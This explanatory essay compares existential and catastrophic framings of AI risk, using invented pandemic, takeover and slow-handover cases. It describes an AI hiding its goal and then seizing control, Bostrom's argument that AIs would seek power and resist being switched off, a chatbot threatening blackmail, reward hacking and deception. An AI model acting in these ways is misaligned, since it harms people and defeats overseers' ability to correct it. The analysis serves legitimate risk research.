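# Existential and Catastrophic Framings of AI Risk and What Each Adds to the Analysis

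## What "existential" and "catastrophic" mean when applied to AI

Researchers, companies and governments describe the gravest dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) in two ways. The existential framing describes AI risk by what humanity would permanently lose, either its existence or most of what its future could hold. The catastrophic framing describes it by the size and likelihood of harm, such as deaths, damage or disruption, whether or not people could recover. Philosophers developed most of the existential vocabulary, while the catastrophic vocabulary comes more from disaster planning and safety engineering. The framings overlap, since an event that killed everyone would be both an enormous harm and a permanent loss. They differ on disasters that kill many people but allow humanity to recover, and on permanent losses in which nobody dies.

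Assessing AI risk involves choosing which outcomes to consider, explaining how they could come about, estimating their likelihood and recommending safeguards. The question is what describing a risk as existential adds to that work beyond standard catastrophic-risk analysis, and what it leaves out or makes harder.

### How standard analysis defines risk

*Resetting the frame* (Rhodes, Baum and colleagues, 2016) gives the traditional equation for risk in its simplest form, as the magnitude of the potential damage multiplied by the probability that it will occur. By this measure, a one-in-a-thousand chance of 800 million deaths counts the same as 800,000 certain deaths. But Rhodes and colleagues do not judge risks by this product alone, since they hold that damage on the scale of a tenth of humanity deserves attention even when its probability seems low.

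Disaster planners break severity and likelihood down further. *Disaster risk* (2017), from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), defines the risk as the loss of life, injury or damage to assets that could occur in a given period, and treats it as a function of hazard, exposure, vulnerability and capacity. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a fault line or a virus. PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk* defines exposure as the situation of people, buildings and other assets in places prone to the hazard. UNDRR's *Vulnerability* (2017) covers the physical, social, economic and environmental conditions that make a community more susceptible to harm. Capacity is the resources people have for coping, such as hospitals, stockpiles and trained staff. PreventionWeb treats risk as the product of hazard, exposure and vulnerability, so there is no risk if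 any of the three is zero. For example, a strong earthquake under an empty desert is a hazard but poses no disaster risk because nobody is exposed to it.

The scheme transfers to AI with some adjustment. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) models each danger as a hazard, an event and a consequence. For biological weapons, the hazard is an AI model with the relevant capabilities, the event is the release of a biological agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Chin treats the capability as the hazard because it also serves medical research and may never lead to harm. Exposure is harder to apply to AI because, while only some people live near a volcano, a contagious disease or an AI system with access to networks everywhere can reach nearly everyone.

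### Existential risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the term "existential risk" into this field. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) sorts risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). A stolen car is a personal, endurable loss, and a genocide is a local, terminal one. A risk is existential if it is both global and terminal, meaning that the outcome would either wipe out all intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom classed a world war with conventional weapons, or a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years, as horrible but endurable, because humanity could eventually recover.

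Convergence Analysis, a research group, has listed this definition alongside the later ones. In a 2013 restatement, Bostrom wrote of "premature" extinction and of the destruction of potential for "desirable" future development. The word "premature" excludes an end that comes after humanity has achieved all it could, and "desirable" is needed because a civilisation can grow richer and more powerful while losing any chance of a future worth wanting.

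The philosopher Toby Ord (2020) gives a shorter definition in *The Precipice*, where existential risks are those that "threaten the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" and an existential catastrophe is that destruction. He includes nearly complete losses, where some minor kinds of flourishing or a remote chance of recovery remain, but excludes new dark ages, terrible though they would be. He does not specify how much potential must be lost, so borderline cases are hard to judge.

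Writers often confuse existential risk with existential catastrophe. Convergence Analysis cites a model of laboratory-made pandemics in which the researchers Millett and Snyder-Beattie gave each pandemic a one in ten thousand chance of "causing an existential risk". The figure makes sense as the chance of an existential catastrophe rather than of a risk, since any global pandemic carries some risk of extinction.

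Extinction, the death of all human beings, is only one kind of existential catastrophe. Ord also lists an unrecoverable collapse, which leaves people without civilisation, and an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation continues in a terrible form with little or no value. All three involve lock-in, a point after which certain values, institutions or holders of power (or their absence) become effectively permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) similarly lists extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment as possible outcomes of AI. In permanent disempowerment, people survive, perhaps in comfort, but lose for good any real influence over the course of civilisation. A death toll doesn't measure that loss. An extraordinary death toll can also make a disaster look existential when the survivors may be able to rebuild.

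"Existential" also has a sense unrelated to survival. In existentialist philosophy, the tradition of Kierkegaard and Sartre, it concerns how people make themselves who they are through their choices. The philosophers Tubert and Tiehen draw on that tradition in their term "existentialist risk", the risk that an AI able to choose its own deepest values chooses ones unlike ours. An existential crisis in the everyday sense, a loss of meaning, is closer to what Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call "ikigai risks", after a Japanese word for a purpose in life. In these scenarios people are safe and well off, but AI does better than they do at everything that used to give their lives meaning. On Bostrom's and Ord's definitions, such a loss is existential only if it also destroys most of humanity's potential.

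### Global catastrophic risk

"Catastrophic" is a looser term. Bostrom and the astrobiologist Milan Ćirković, editors of the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, applied it to anything that might do "serious damage to human well-being on a global scale". They considered an earthquake that caused 10,000 deaths or 10 billion dollars of damage too small, and a pandemic that killed 10 million people, or a loss of 10 trillion dollars, clearly large enough. They saw no need to set an exact threshold between these levels. Baum's (2009) review of the book nevertheless gave roughly 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars as the definition.

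Others have set a much higher threshold. *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues, 2016) was written for the Global Priorities Project and the Future of Humanity Institute. Gizmodo quoted the Global Priorities Project's threshold as the death of about a tenth of the world's population, or a comparable impact. A tenth of today's population is more than 800 million people, about eighty times the 2008 figure. The choice of threshold affects how real events are classed. HuffPost put the death toll of the 1918 influenza at as many as one person in twenty, and that of the Black Death at nearer one in six. The 1918 pandemic therefore easily passes the 10 million threshold but falls short of a tenth. Some researchers have set the threshold at a quarter of humanity. Others use no death toll and define a global catastrophe as an event that exceeds civilisation's resilience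 and makes it collapse.

Writers also differ on whether catastrophic risks include existential ones. Chin counts as catastrophic any risk of widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global social and political order, and treats existential risks as a subset. Grey and Segerie, by contrast, define a catastrophic risk as one that affects about a tenth of the world's people but allows eventual recovery, and an existential risk as one that does not allow recovery. Their threshold counts people affected, so it is much easier to meet than one that counts deaths. The least confusing usage is to reserve "global catastrophe" for very large worldwide harm from which recovery may be possible, and to use the catastrophic framing to measure any harm, permanent or not.

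### Alignment and misalignment

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend them to pursue. The first difficulty is deciding whose intentions count. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls a system misaligned if it tends to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of developers, users, specific communities or society as a whole, depending on the context. One of its examples is an early version of a leading chatbot that threatened to blackmail and expose a user, which nobody had intended. Different groups' intentions can also conflict with each other. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) notes that a system that follows its developer's wishes may refuse a user's instructions. The same paper distinguishes alignment from control. A system perfectly aligned with its developer stays controllable,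 but safety measures might also keep a misaligned system under control. Researchers dispute whether such measures would still work on highly capable systems.

Value misalignment is a difference between what an AI system aims at and what its makers, its users or humanity would want it to aim at. It does not require malice. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) compares it with people cutting down a rainforest, who have no wish to hurt the animals but still destroy their home.

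Not every misalignment ends in catastrophe. A robot that knocks over a vase leaves things only slightly worse than if nobody had switched it on. Marklund and colleagues measure how bad an outcome is against two reference points. Baseline value is what people would get if nobody deployed the agent, and anything below it counts as harm. Orthogonal value is what people would get from a course of events unconnected to their preferences, roughly a world without the benefits that human activity has built up. The further an agent moves the outcome from baseline towards orthogonal value, the greater the catastrophe. They sum value over the whole future and give later years less weight, so a permanent loss scores worse than a temporary one, other things equal, but is not a separate category.

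### Three invented cases

Three invented cases allow a comparison of the framings on the same material. Their facts are stipulations and carry no forecast.

In the pandemic case, a small group starts a pandemic with the help of an AI system, which does what the group asks against its developer's wishes. The disease kills a tenth of humanity, a little over 800 million people, within three years. Trade and schooling break down in many countries. But governments, knowledge and industry survive, and living standards recover within two generations.

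In the takeover case, a company trains an AI system to run research and industrial operations, and the system ends up pursuing a goal its makers did not want. It hides this until it can act, then takes control of the infrastructure it needs within weeks. Most or all people die, and any survivors have no say in what happens next. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) quotes the International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control, which covers situations where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible", and in the takeover case it is impossible.

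In the slow handover case, people, firms and states pass decisions to AI systems over forty years because the systems decide faster and usually better. There is no single disaster, and incomes rise throughout. Elections and board meetings continue, but by the end nobody can understand or reverse the arrangements that voters and boards nominally govern. The resulting future has only a small part of the value people could otherwise have given it.

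Bostrom had already sketched something like the takeover case in 2002. In his example, someone tells a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human intellect, to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the matter of the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. The slow handover resembles what he called a "whimper", though he used that term for a posthuman civilisation that drifts irrevocably away from nearly everything people value.

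| Case | Stipulated loss | Catastrophic framing | Existential framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | A tenth of humanity dies; society recovers | Global catastrophe | No existential catastrophe |
| Takeover | Most or all people die or lose all say, for good | Harm at or near the largest possible size | Existential catastrophe, by extinction or permanent disempowerment |
| Slow handover | No disaster; human influence ends for good | Below every threshold in deaths or money; perhaps severe disruption | Existential catastrophe, by permanent disempowerment |

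The existential entry for the pandemic depends entirely on the recovery. If the same disease killed the same number of people but the survivors could never rebuild, that entry would change. The catastrophic entry for the slow handover is open to dispute. Chin includes gradual loss of control among six catastrophic AI risks, so an analyst with a broad enough notion of disruption can count it, but one who looks only for disasters cannot. Sienicki and Sienicki split the probability of an existential outcome into a part that comes with a civilisation-scale catastrophe and a part that comes without one. The slow handover belongs in the second part, which they warn against dropping unless the analyst explicitly assumes it to be zero.

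A framing adds to the analysis only if it changes what an assessor notices, predicts, estimates or does. Calling the slow handover existential adds something if it leads a reviewer to look for irreversible decisions, but not if a list of expected harms would have led to the same checks, figures and safeguards. The same test applies to a death toll for the pandemic case, which could add something by changing how much vaccine a government stockpiles.

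## Choosing which outcomes to assess

An assessor has to say which outcomes an assessment covers before anyone can estimate how likely they are. One possible outcome to list is "existential catastrophe", but people who use the term disagree about which events it includes. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) tests each candidate definition against cases it seems to get wrong. Some of these definitions would exclude the slow handover case from an assessment.

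### Why extinction is too narrow

Greaves finds two faults with the simplest candidate, the extinction of the human species. First, it lacks Bostrom's qualifier "premature", which is needed because humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does. Second, the species is the wrong thing to track. If humans evolved into a new species, or gave way to other beings that were as intelligent and as capable of a good life, the disappearance of *Homo sapiens* need not be a loss from an impartial point of view. Greaves includes AI among the possible successors, and adds that even an AI that felt nothing might avert the catastrophe if it created many other beings with good lives.

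Her improved version is the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life, where "sentient" means able to have experiences such as pleasure and pain. "Earth-originating" refers to where life began, so people who had settled other planets would count as survivors if Earth became uninhabitable, but an unrelated alien civilisation would not make up for the end of life from Earth.

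Sienicki and Sienicki class biological human extinction as existential because they assume it would also end humanity's prospects. They note that an assessor who thinks successors could carry on those prospects must define continuity and revise the classification. Anyone assessing an AI takeover should therefore say whether a world of AI systems could count as humanity's continuation.

Even the improved version leaves out disasters with survivors, such as the unrecoverable collapse and dystopia on Ord's list. Greaves adds extreme climate change that permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support. To include such cases, Greaves counts any event that is about as bad as premature extinction, or worse.

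### Lost value, judged afterwards or beforehand

Under the first definition of this broader kind, an existential catastrophe is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Greaves measures that value by how much difference immediate, painless extinction would make.

Whether an outcome is an existential catastrophe then depends on what happens afterward. Suppose a group uses AI to impose totalitarian rule on the world, and its rule looks permanent. If the regime turns out to be short-lived, the takeover was not an existential catastrophe, so people living under it could not be certain that one had occurred. An assessor can still use the definition, because a high chance that such a takeover would last is a high existential risk.

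Judging events by their results also means that some that seem harmless count as existential catastrophes. Greaves imagines helping someone to cross a road. This slightly changes which people come to exist later and, through a chain of events nobody could have foreseen, leads a century later to a permanent totalitarian takeover. By the definition, helping the person across was an existential catastrophe. Counting only the harm within an event, as the deaths in the 2004 Boxing Day tsunami were part of the tsunami, would exclude the central examples too, because most of the loss in any existential catastrophe, including extinction, lies in the future that follows. Greaves treats the road-crossing result as odd but not fatal to the definition, since it gives nobody a reason to spend resources on preventing road-crossings. Still, if the definition requires the loss to be foreseeable, it is simpler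 to judge events beforehand.

That means using expected value, the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probabilities. Greaves's condition for an event C to be an existential catastrophe is, in simplified notation:

E − E(C) > α × (E − E(X))

Here E is the expected value of the future given present evidence, E(C) is its expected value if C happened, and E(X) is its expected value if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. The number α is the minimum fraction that must be lost. Greaves suggests that 90% would be suitable but that 50% would also be reasonable.

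Whether a takeover counts as an existential catastrophe can depend on the choice of α. Suppose the future has an expected value of 100, and a value of 0 after extinction. A takeover that leaves an 80% chance of a worthless future and a 20% chance of full recovery reduces the expected value to 20. This 80% loss is an existential catastrophe if α is 50% but not if it is 90%, even though people would face the same takeover in both cases.

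The phrase "if C happened" also needs care. In a case that Greaves calls "Secret lock-in", a dictatorship takes over the world and AI makes its rule permanent, but only its inner circle knows this. Everyone else still hopes to overthrow it. If they learned the truth, their estimate of the future's value would fall sharply, even though the discovery had done no damage. Greaves therefore prefers to calculate E(C) from what C would cause rather than from what people would believe on learning of it. Similarly, an audit that finds a dangerous flaw in an AI system reveals a danger but does not add to it.

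The date of the evidence matters too. If everyone has known about a permanent dictatorship since 2010, an evaluator in 2023 has already taken it into account, so adding it again changes nothing. Greaves's most direct answer is to judge the event by the evidence people had before it happened.

### Lost potential

Bostrom and Ord define existential catastrophe in terms of the loss of humanity's potential. Greaves considers three meanings of "potential". One is the value of the best future that remains possible. But hardly anything becomes strictly impossible. Greaves gives the example of a global dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown. The best future is still possible, so on this reading no potential has been lost, yet almost anyone worried about permanent dictatorship would want to count the takeover as an existential catastrophe. With the numbers above, and a dictatorship worth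 nothing, the takeover would reduce expected value from 100 to 1.

Potential could instead mean how well things would go if humanity acted as well as it could. Greaves rejects this definition because it would exclude many of the feared scenarios, such as a permanent dictatorship, which come about because people do not act well. The remaining option is to let potential reflect how likely the better and worse futures are, which makes it the same as expected value. She concludes that it is less confusing to talk about expected value directly.

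Her preferred definition is an event that causes the permanent loss of a large fraction of humanity's expected value. She adds "permanent" to exclude an admittedly unrealistic case in which a sadist creates an astronomical number of people, tortures them all, and dies, after which life returns to normal. The suffering could outweigh everything good in the rest of the future, but in practice people worry about losses that never end.

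### What an assessor cannot observe

Nobody can observe that a loss is permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that neither a society's failure to recover by a particular date nor a low estimated chance of recovery proves that it will never recover. A claim of permanence needs separate evidence about what would keep preventing recovery. For the takeover case, that might be evidence that the AI system controlled every means people could use to resist it. Evidence that it had killed billions would not be enough. Classifying an outcome as existential therefore always involves a forecast, whereas survivors can at least try to count the dead.

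The verdict also depends on a theory of what is valuable. On the "total" view in population ethics, an outcome's value is the sum of the well-being of everyone who ever lives, so premature extinction is enormously bad because it prevents so many good lives. Greaves notes that this conclusion is less clear on "person-affecting" views, which judge outcomes by how they affect particular people. It is also less clear for those who give preventing suffering much more weight than promoting happiness. Some people even think humanity's early extinction would be good because of what humans do to other animals. Someone who holds one of these views may still regard permanent tyranny as an existential catastrophe, but could not judge how bad it is by comparing it with extinction. Assessors who agree on the facts could therefore choose different outcomes to assess.

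The three invented cases show where the definitions part ways.

| Definition | Pandemic | Takeover | Slow handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction of the human species | No | Only if everyone dies | No |
| Premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life | No | Only if everyone dies and leaves no sentient successor | No |
| Large loss of value, judged afterwards | No | Yes, unless the AI system's future is itself valuable | Yes |
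| Large loss of expected value, judged beforehand | No, unless recovery looked unlikely | Yes, if its control looked likely to last and its future looked poor | Yes for the whole process, but perhaps for no single step |
| Loss of the best possible future | No | Yes, but a slim chance of escape would change this | Yes, but a slim chance of reversal would change this |

People living through the pandemic case would not know that society would recover. If the evidence in the second year pointed to a permanent collapse, the pandemic would count as an existential catastrophe at that point under the expected-value definition, even though the survivors later rebuilt.

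Both extinction definitions count a takeover only if no one survives. They would exclude one that left a few thousand people alive but with no say in anything. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay on priorities for the long-term future, compares people in that position to giant pandas, which humans have chosen to conserve.

The expected-value definition is hard to apply to the slow handover because the handover has no single event to evaluate. Suppose the future's expected value starts at 100 and each year's delegation reduces it by 2, leaving 20 after forty years. The whole process removes 80%, but no single year comes near the threshold, and even the last removes less than a tenth of what was left. An assessor who examined each decision separately would never find an existential catastrophe. One of Greaves's alternative definitions avoids this problem by comparing the future's expected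 value at two dates, which could be forty years apart. It relies on objective chances rather than anyone's evidence, and she finds it unhelpfully complicated because somebody would have to decide which level of scientific description supplies the chances.

### The objection to defining risk by value

Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, object to all definitions of this kind. They argue that research on existential risk is dominated by a "techno-utopian approach" based on three beliefs: transhumanism, the view that there is value in going beyond the present human form; total utilitarianism, the view that we should aim for the greatest sum of well-being; and strong longtermism, the view that the long-run future should sometimes, or usually, determine what people do now. The later book version of *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) states the objection more directly, arguing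 that any definition based on lost value ties the field to a particular group's values.

Cremer and Kemp's clearest example comes from Bostrom's 2013 work, which treats a failure to reach "technological maturity" as existential. Technological maturity is roughly the highest achievable level of economic productivity and control over nature. By that standard, a society that lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major technical progress would belong in the same category as one that died in a nuclear war next year. Cremer and Kemp doubt that most people would accept this, and they cite a survey of philosophers in which fewer than a quarter identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism.

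Ord's definition doesn't specify what humanity's "potential" is. He proposes that humanity first make itself safe and then settle that question in a "Long Reflection". Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can identify threats to humanity's potential without some idea of what it is. They think vague terms can be worse than Bostrom's wording because they can hide a researcher's values, while his wording at least makes them explicit. Vague terms also make results hard to replicate, since the definitions don't specify how severe the loss must be or how likely it must be to last.

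The objection is stronger for some outcomes than for others. People of nearly every moral outlook would condemn the takeover case if most people died. The slow handover is much more contested. Someone who cares only about well-being might consider it a success if incomes rose and decisions were competent, while someone who values self-government would see a grave loss even if everyone were content. Stipulating that the future has only a small part of its possible value settles that dispute in advance, which no one could do in a real assessment.

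Cremer and Kemp propose to divide the work into four kinds of inquiry:

- Catastrophic risks: what causes global catastrophes and how likely they are.
- Extinction risks: what contributes to the probability of human extinction, including global catastrophes.
- Extinction ethics: whether, and why, human extinction would be bad.
- Existential ethics: which forms of society are better or worse, and so what would count as an existential risk.

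They regard the two kinds of risk as suited to scientific analysis and the two kinds of ethics as mainly philosophical. They accept that some questions need both, and that risk analysis will always be partly subjective. The separation would at least prevent one mistake. When Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six, the media repeatedly reported this as the chance of extinction.

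The proposal would also change how an assessor treats lesser disasters. Cremer and Kemp argue that nobody understands societies well enough to cleanly separate existential disasters from merely catastrophic ones. They would instead ask how much an event adds to the overall probability of extinction, and by what plausible routes. An assessment of extinction risk would then still include the pandemic case, because a world weakened by the pandemic might cope badly with a second disaster.

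### Exceptional measures

Cremer and Kemp also warn that studying existential risk could cause harm. If the stakes seem high enough, almost any preventive measure can seem justified. They describe a "Stomp Reflex", in which governments respond to a threat by using emergency powers to reassert their own authority. The United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the September 11 attacks, and its provisions came to support a large surveillance network. The threat of nuclear war led the country to give the president sole power to launch a nuclear attack. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study of natural disasters by Bjørnskov and Voigt, which found more deaths where governments used more emergency provisions, after controlling for the size and severity of the disaster.

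Cremer and Kemp's main example from existential-risk research is Bostrom's "Vulnerable World Hypothesis". Bostrom considered what it would take to protect civilisation if some future invention allowed individuals to destroy it. His answer included preventive policing and worldwide surveillance, possibly with everyone wearing a device fitted with cameras and microphones. They acknowledge that some readers take this as speculation about a hypothetical world, but point out that the paper lists policy implications. A surveillance system like this could help create a permanent tyranny, one of the outcomes it is supposed to prevent.

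The historical examples do not show that value-based definitions are to blame. Governments feared terrorism and nuclear war because of the deaths and destruction they would cause, and needed no theory of humanity's potential to justify their response. Replacing "existential" with "extinction" would not remove that danger.

An assessment should also cover the outcomes of preventive measures. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives an example in which terrorists have a 1% chance of killing everyone with advanced bioweapons this century, and a strong world government would reduce that chance to zero. But it would also lock in more authoritarian control and make the future 5% less valuable for as long as civilisation lasted. If the future is worth 100, the expected value is 99 without the world government and 95 with it. An assessor who listed only existential catastrophes would recommend the world government,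 because a permanent loss of 5% is too small to count as one.

### More descriptive definitions

A purely descriptive definition uses no terms such as "value" or "desirable". Greaves reports that Ord and the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt have both suggested advantages to such a definition. Scientists might discuss the subject more readily, and the definition would work differently where people disagree about values. Greaves is not convinced that either point ultimately favours a descriptive definition. She says the only existing definitions that are purely descriptive are those based on extinction, which is too narrow.

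Permanent tyranny and permanent disempowerment are the outcomes an assessment is most likely to leave out, because counts of deaths and economic losses miss them. Political indicators would help, such as whether voters can still change who governs them or whether a ministry can take a decision back from an AI system. But somebody has to choose the indicators, and Sienicki and Sienicki note that classing disempowerment as existential involves judgements about which forms of influence matter and whose interests count. Cremer and Kemp assign tyranny to existential ethics and suggest starting with the dystopias that most moral theories would reject. An assessor who adopted only the two scientific parts of their scheme would therefore omit tyranny.

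Greaves describes a middle course, which is to start from a value-based definition, work out which real events it seems to pick out, and then describe those events in plainer terms. The resulting description is narrower, and somebody with different moral or factual beliefs may think it leaves out important cases, but it focuses attention on something people can study. She suggests that the value-based concept could motivate separate, less value-laden studies of particular events, such as lock-in scenarios involving AI.

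*Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a paper on climate risk, calls the usual definition of existential risk "deeply ambiguous" and replaces it with several descriptive terms. "Global decimation risk" is the probability that, within a stated period of years or decades, at least 10% of the world's people die and critical systems such as food supply are severely disrupted. "Global catastrophic risk" raises the threshold to 25%, and extinction risk is defined separately. Kemp and colleagues chose 10% to mark a loss with historical precedent and 25% to mark one without, and they admit that both thresholds are partly arbitrary. The pandemic case could meet the 10% threshold but would fall far short of 25%.

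Forecasters need the same precision. In 2022, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters" with strong records of prediction about such dangers. The questions defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. A takeover that left 4,000 people alive would therefore have counted as extinction in the tournament, even though humanity would still exist.

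### A procedure for listing outcomes

An assessor can begin without settling these disputes by listing each outcome separately instead of using a single entry for "existential catastrophe". A reader who cares only about extinction can find that figure, and a reader who thinks the slow handover is harmless can ignore its entry without rejecting the rest. The outcomes may overlap, so their probabilities cannot simply be added up.

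Each outcome then needs a threshold and a time span. The entries below are one way to fill them in for the three cases.

| Outcome | Threshold | Time span | Evidence on recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe | At least a tenth of humanity dies | Deaths within five years, starting before 2100 | Food supply, schooling and living standards |
| Extinction | No human being remains alive | Before 2100 | None needed |
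| Irreversible collapse | Survivors cannot rebuild a viable civilisation | Collapse begins before 2100 | Reasons why rebuilding would stay impossible |
| Permanent disempowerment | People cannot change or withdraw the authority of AI systems | Loss of authority begins before 2100 | Reasons why no realistic way back would remain |

For the permanent outcomes, the time span limits only when the loss begins. An assessor who wants an outcome that people could check might substitute "no recovery within two centuries", but should label it as a different outcome. The assessor also needs to define recovery. Sienicki and Sienicki count a society as recovered if it regains enough capacity for a viable human future, even if it doesn't restore its old institutions or technology.

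Finally, assessors should specify who will judge recovery, and on what evidence. Statistical agencies could track most of what matters after the pandemic. Whether people still have a meaningful say is both a political and a technical question, and Cremer and Kemp would put questions of this kind to citizens' assemblies and other democratic bodies. In the slow handover, the judges would also need advice from sources other than the AI systems whose authority they were examining. They would have to report while people could still take decisions back, so the criteria and review dates would need to be set at the start. In the takeover case, nobody could judge afterwards, so a judgment would be useful only if people made it beforehand.

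## Describing what goes wrong when an AI's values are misaligned

After listing the outcomes, an assessor has to describe what could be wrong with an AI system that caused them. The usual answer for takeover is value misalignment, but people use that term for different things. Many engineers treat misalignment as a product fault they can observe, measure and try to fix. Bostrom and others describe a conflict of goals between humanity and a more powerful agent. The philosophers Ariela Tubert and Justin Tiehen focus on freedom because they think an AI system with human-like intelligence could reject the values its makers gave it. These three descriptions lead to different tests and safeguards.

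### A fault in a product

Dung (2023), in *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks*, defines the alignment problem as the challenge of building AI systems that try to do what their designers want. He refers to designers to keep the problem technical and separate from the ethical question of whose values a system should follow. A system that is aligned in this sense could still do enormous harm if its designers were malicious.

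Misalignment concerns what a system tries to do, so a system can perform badly without being misaligned. A simple chess program that loses to mediocre opponents is still trying to win but isn't good at chess. Good behaviour doesn't prove alignment either, since operators may be keeping a misaligned system under control. An assessor who only counted bad results would therefore class some incompetent systems as misaligned and overlook some misaligned ones.

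Saying that software "tries" to do something requires an account of goals. Dung adopts a minimal one, based on the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in which a system has a goal if attributing that goal to it helps people predict, understand or control its behaviour. This is usually true when a system heads for the same state from many starting points and returns to it after a disturbance. In this sense, a chess program can have the goal of capturing the opponent's queen, whether or not it has any inner life. A goal matches what the designers want if they would be happy for the system to have it.

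His argument from present systems to future ones goes roughly like this:

1. Some existing language models and game-playing agents are misaligned.
2. Their misalignment is hard to detect, predict and remedy, does not depend on one design or training method, and is what machine learning produces by default.
3. More capable systems could do more harm if misaligned, and would probably be harder to align.
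4. So the risk from misalignment grows as AI systems become more capable.

For the first premise he cites chatbots that make offensive remarks or confidently state falsehoods, and game-playing agents that engage in reward hacking, which means scoring highly without doing what the designers intended. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, collects some simpler examples. One agent earned its reward by minimising the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see, so it put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Researchers wanted another system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's top, but it stood the red brick on end and let it fall.

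In both examples the designers rewarded the wrong thing. A system can also learn the wrong goal from a reward that worked well in training, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. One agent learned to open chests with keys but also came to pursue keys for their own sake, so where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Another learned to chop down trees as fast as possible where trees were abundant, and caused deforestation elsewhere. Designers can correct a badly chosen reward, but goal misgeneralisation calls for more varied training and tests in unfamiliar settings.

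The first two premises are fairly secure for the systems researchers have studied, but the third is an extrapolation. A more capable system could clearly do more harm, but it would not obviously be harder to align. Thorstad argues that misgeneralisation should become rarer and narrower as systems learn from a wider range of situations. A modern language model, unlike the agent in the game, can explain why hoarding keys would be a mistake. Dung also finds that misalignment tends to make a system less useful. This gives companies a commercial reason to fix it, so the faults most likely to remain are those that customers don't notice or don't mind.

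If misalignment is a product fault, it should appear at measurable rates in successive generations of AI systems, including those built in new ways, and some fixes should fail in new settings. It would count against the argument if such faults became steadily rarer and less severe as systems became more capable, without a major effort to align them. The remedies are familiar from engineering: clearer specifications, wider testing, monitoring after release, and withdrawal of faulty models.

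All of this fits within standard catastrophic-risk analysis. Chin counts a dangerous capability as a hazard, and an assessor can add a faulty goal to the description of that hazard. Calling the risk existential would not change any of the tests so far. But Dung also identifies a way a misaligned AI system could differ from other dangerous products. Accidents are usually limited in time and space, and misuse needs people to carry it out, but a sufficiently capable misaligned system might keep working against human interests and resist attempts to contain it.

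### A conflict with a more powerful agent

Bostrom's argument for expecting such a conflict combines two claims. The orthogonality thesis is that nearly any level of intelligence could go with nearly any final goal. "Intelligence" here means skill at achieving goals, whether or not the goals are sensible. The instrumental convergence thesis is that certain things, such as survival, power and resources, are useful for achieving a wide range of final goals. In Bostrom's best-known example, a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips cannot make them after someone switches it off, and it can make more of them if it controls more factories.

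In outline, the argument is:

1. A highly intelligent AI system could have almost any final goal, so its makers cannot assume that it will have a humane one.
2. Survival and power would help it to achieve most of the goals it might have.
3. It would therefore probably seek power and resist being switched off.
4. If it were more powerful than humanity and its goals conflicted with human interests, it could permanently disempower people or kill them.

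Thorstad thinks the leading defences of instrumental convergence are too weak to support the conclusion. He distinguishes three claims that are easily confused. The weakest is that power would make many agents more likely to achieve their goals. A stronger claim is that many agents would pursue power. The argument depends on a third, much stronger claim, that many agents would pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

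He compares power to money, which would help him achieve many of his goals. He would not rob a bank for it, even if he could escape punishment, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Many people want more money or influence, but very few try to rule the world. An AI system might similarly find power useful but have other goals that stop it from taking over. To show otherwise, a defender of the argument has to explain why the system would care so little about what happens to people.

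Misalignment comes in degrees, and even a system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned. Thorstad describes two forms that could be severe enough to lead an AI to disempower humanity. In "catastrophic underweighting", an agent gives far too little weight to the harm of disempowering humanity. In "rapid swamping", it may give that harm considerable weight, but it values something else so strongly that an achievable amount of it would outweigh the harm.

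Rapid swamping would make a weak system's good behaviour in tests poor evidence about a stronger one. Suppose an agent scores the disempowerment of humanity as a loss of 1,000 and each unit of some product as a gain of 1. If a takeover would bring it only 500 extra units, it has no reason to attempt one. If new technology raised the gain to 2,000 units, it would have a reason, even though its values hadn't changed. By contrast, if an agent stopped caring about additional units after the first 900, its gain from a takeover would never outweigh the loss.

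To illustrate how an AI system might come to have such values, the computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines asking a superintelligence to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It then gives everyone on Earth tumours so that it can run more medical trials. Thorstad replies that this example assumes the system has a very primitive understanding of the request. When he put the scenario to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model he describes as far from the best available, it refused to consider giving people tumours because its aim would be to save lives and reduce suffering.

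That reply is good evidence against the danger that an advanced system would fail to understand what people meant, but much weaker evidence about what it would do when acting on its own. A system could understand human wishes and give them little weight, and one that was hiding its goals would have given the same reassuring answer. Thorstad himself accepts that such a system would have a reason to deceive people.

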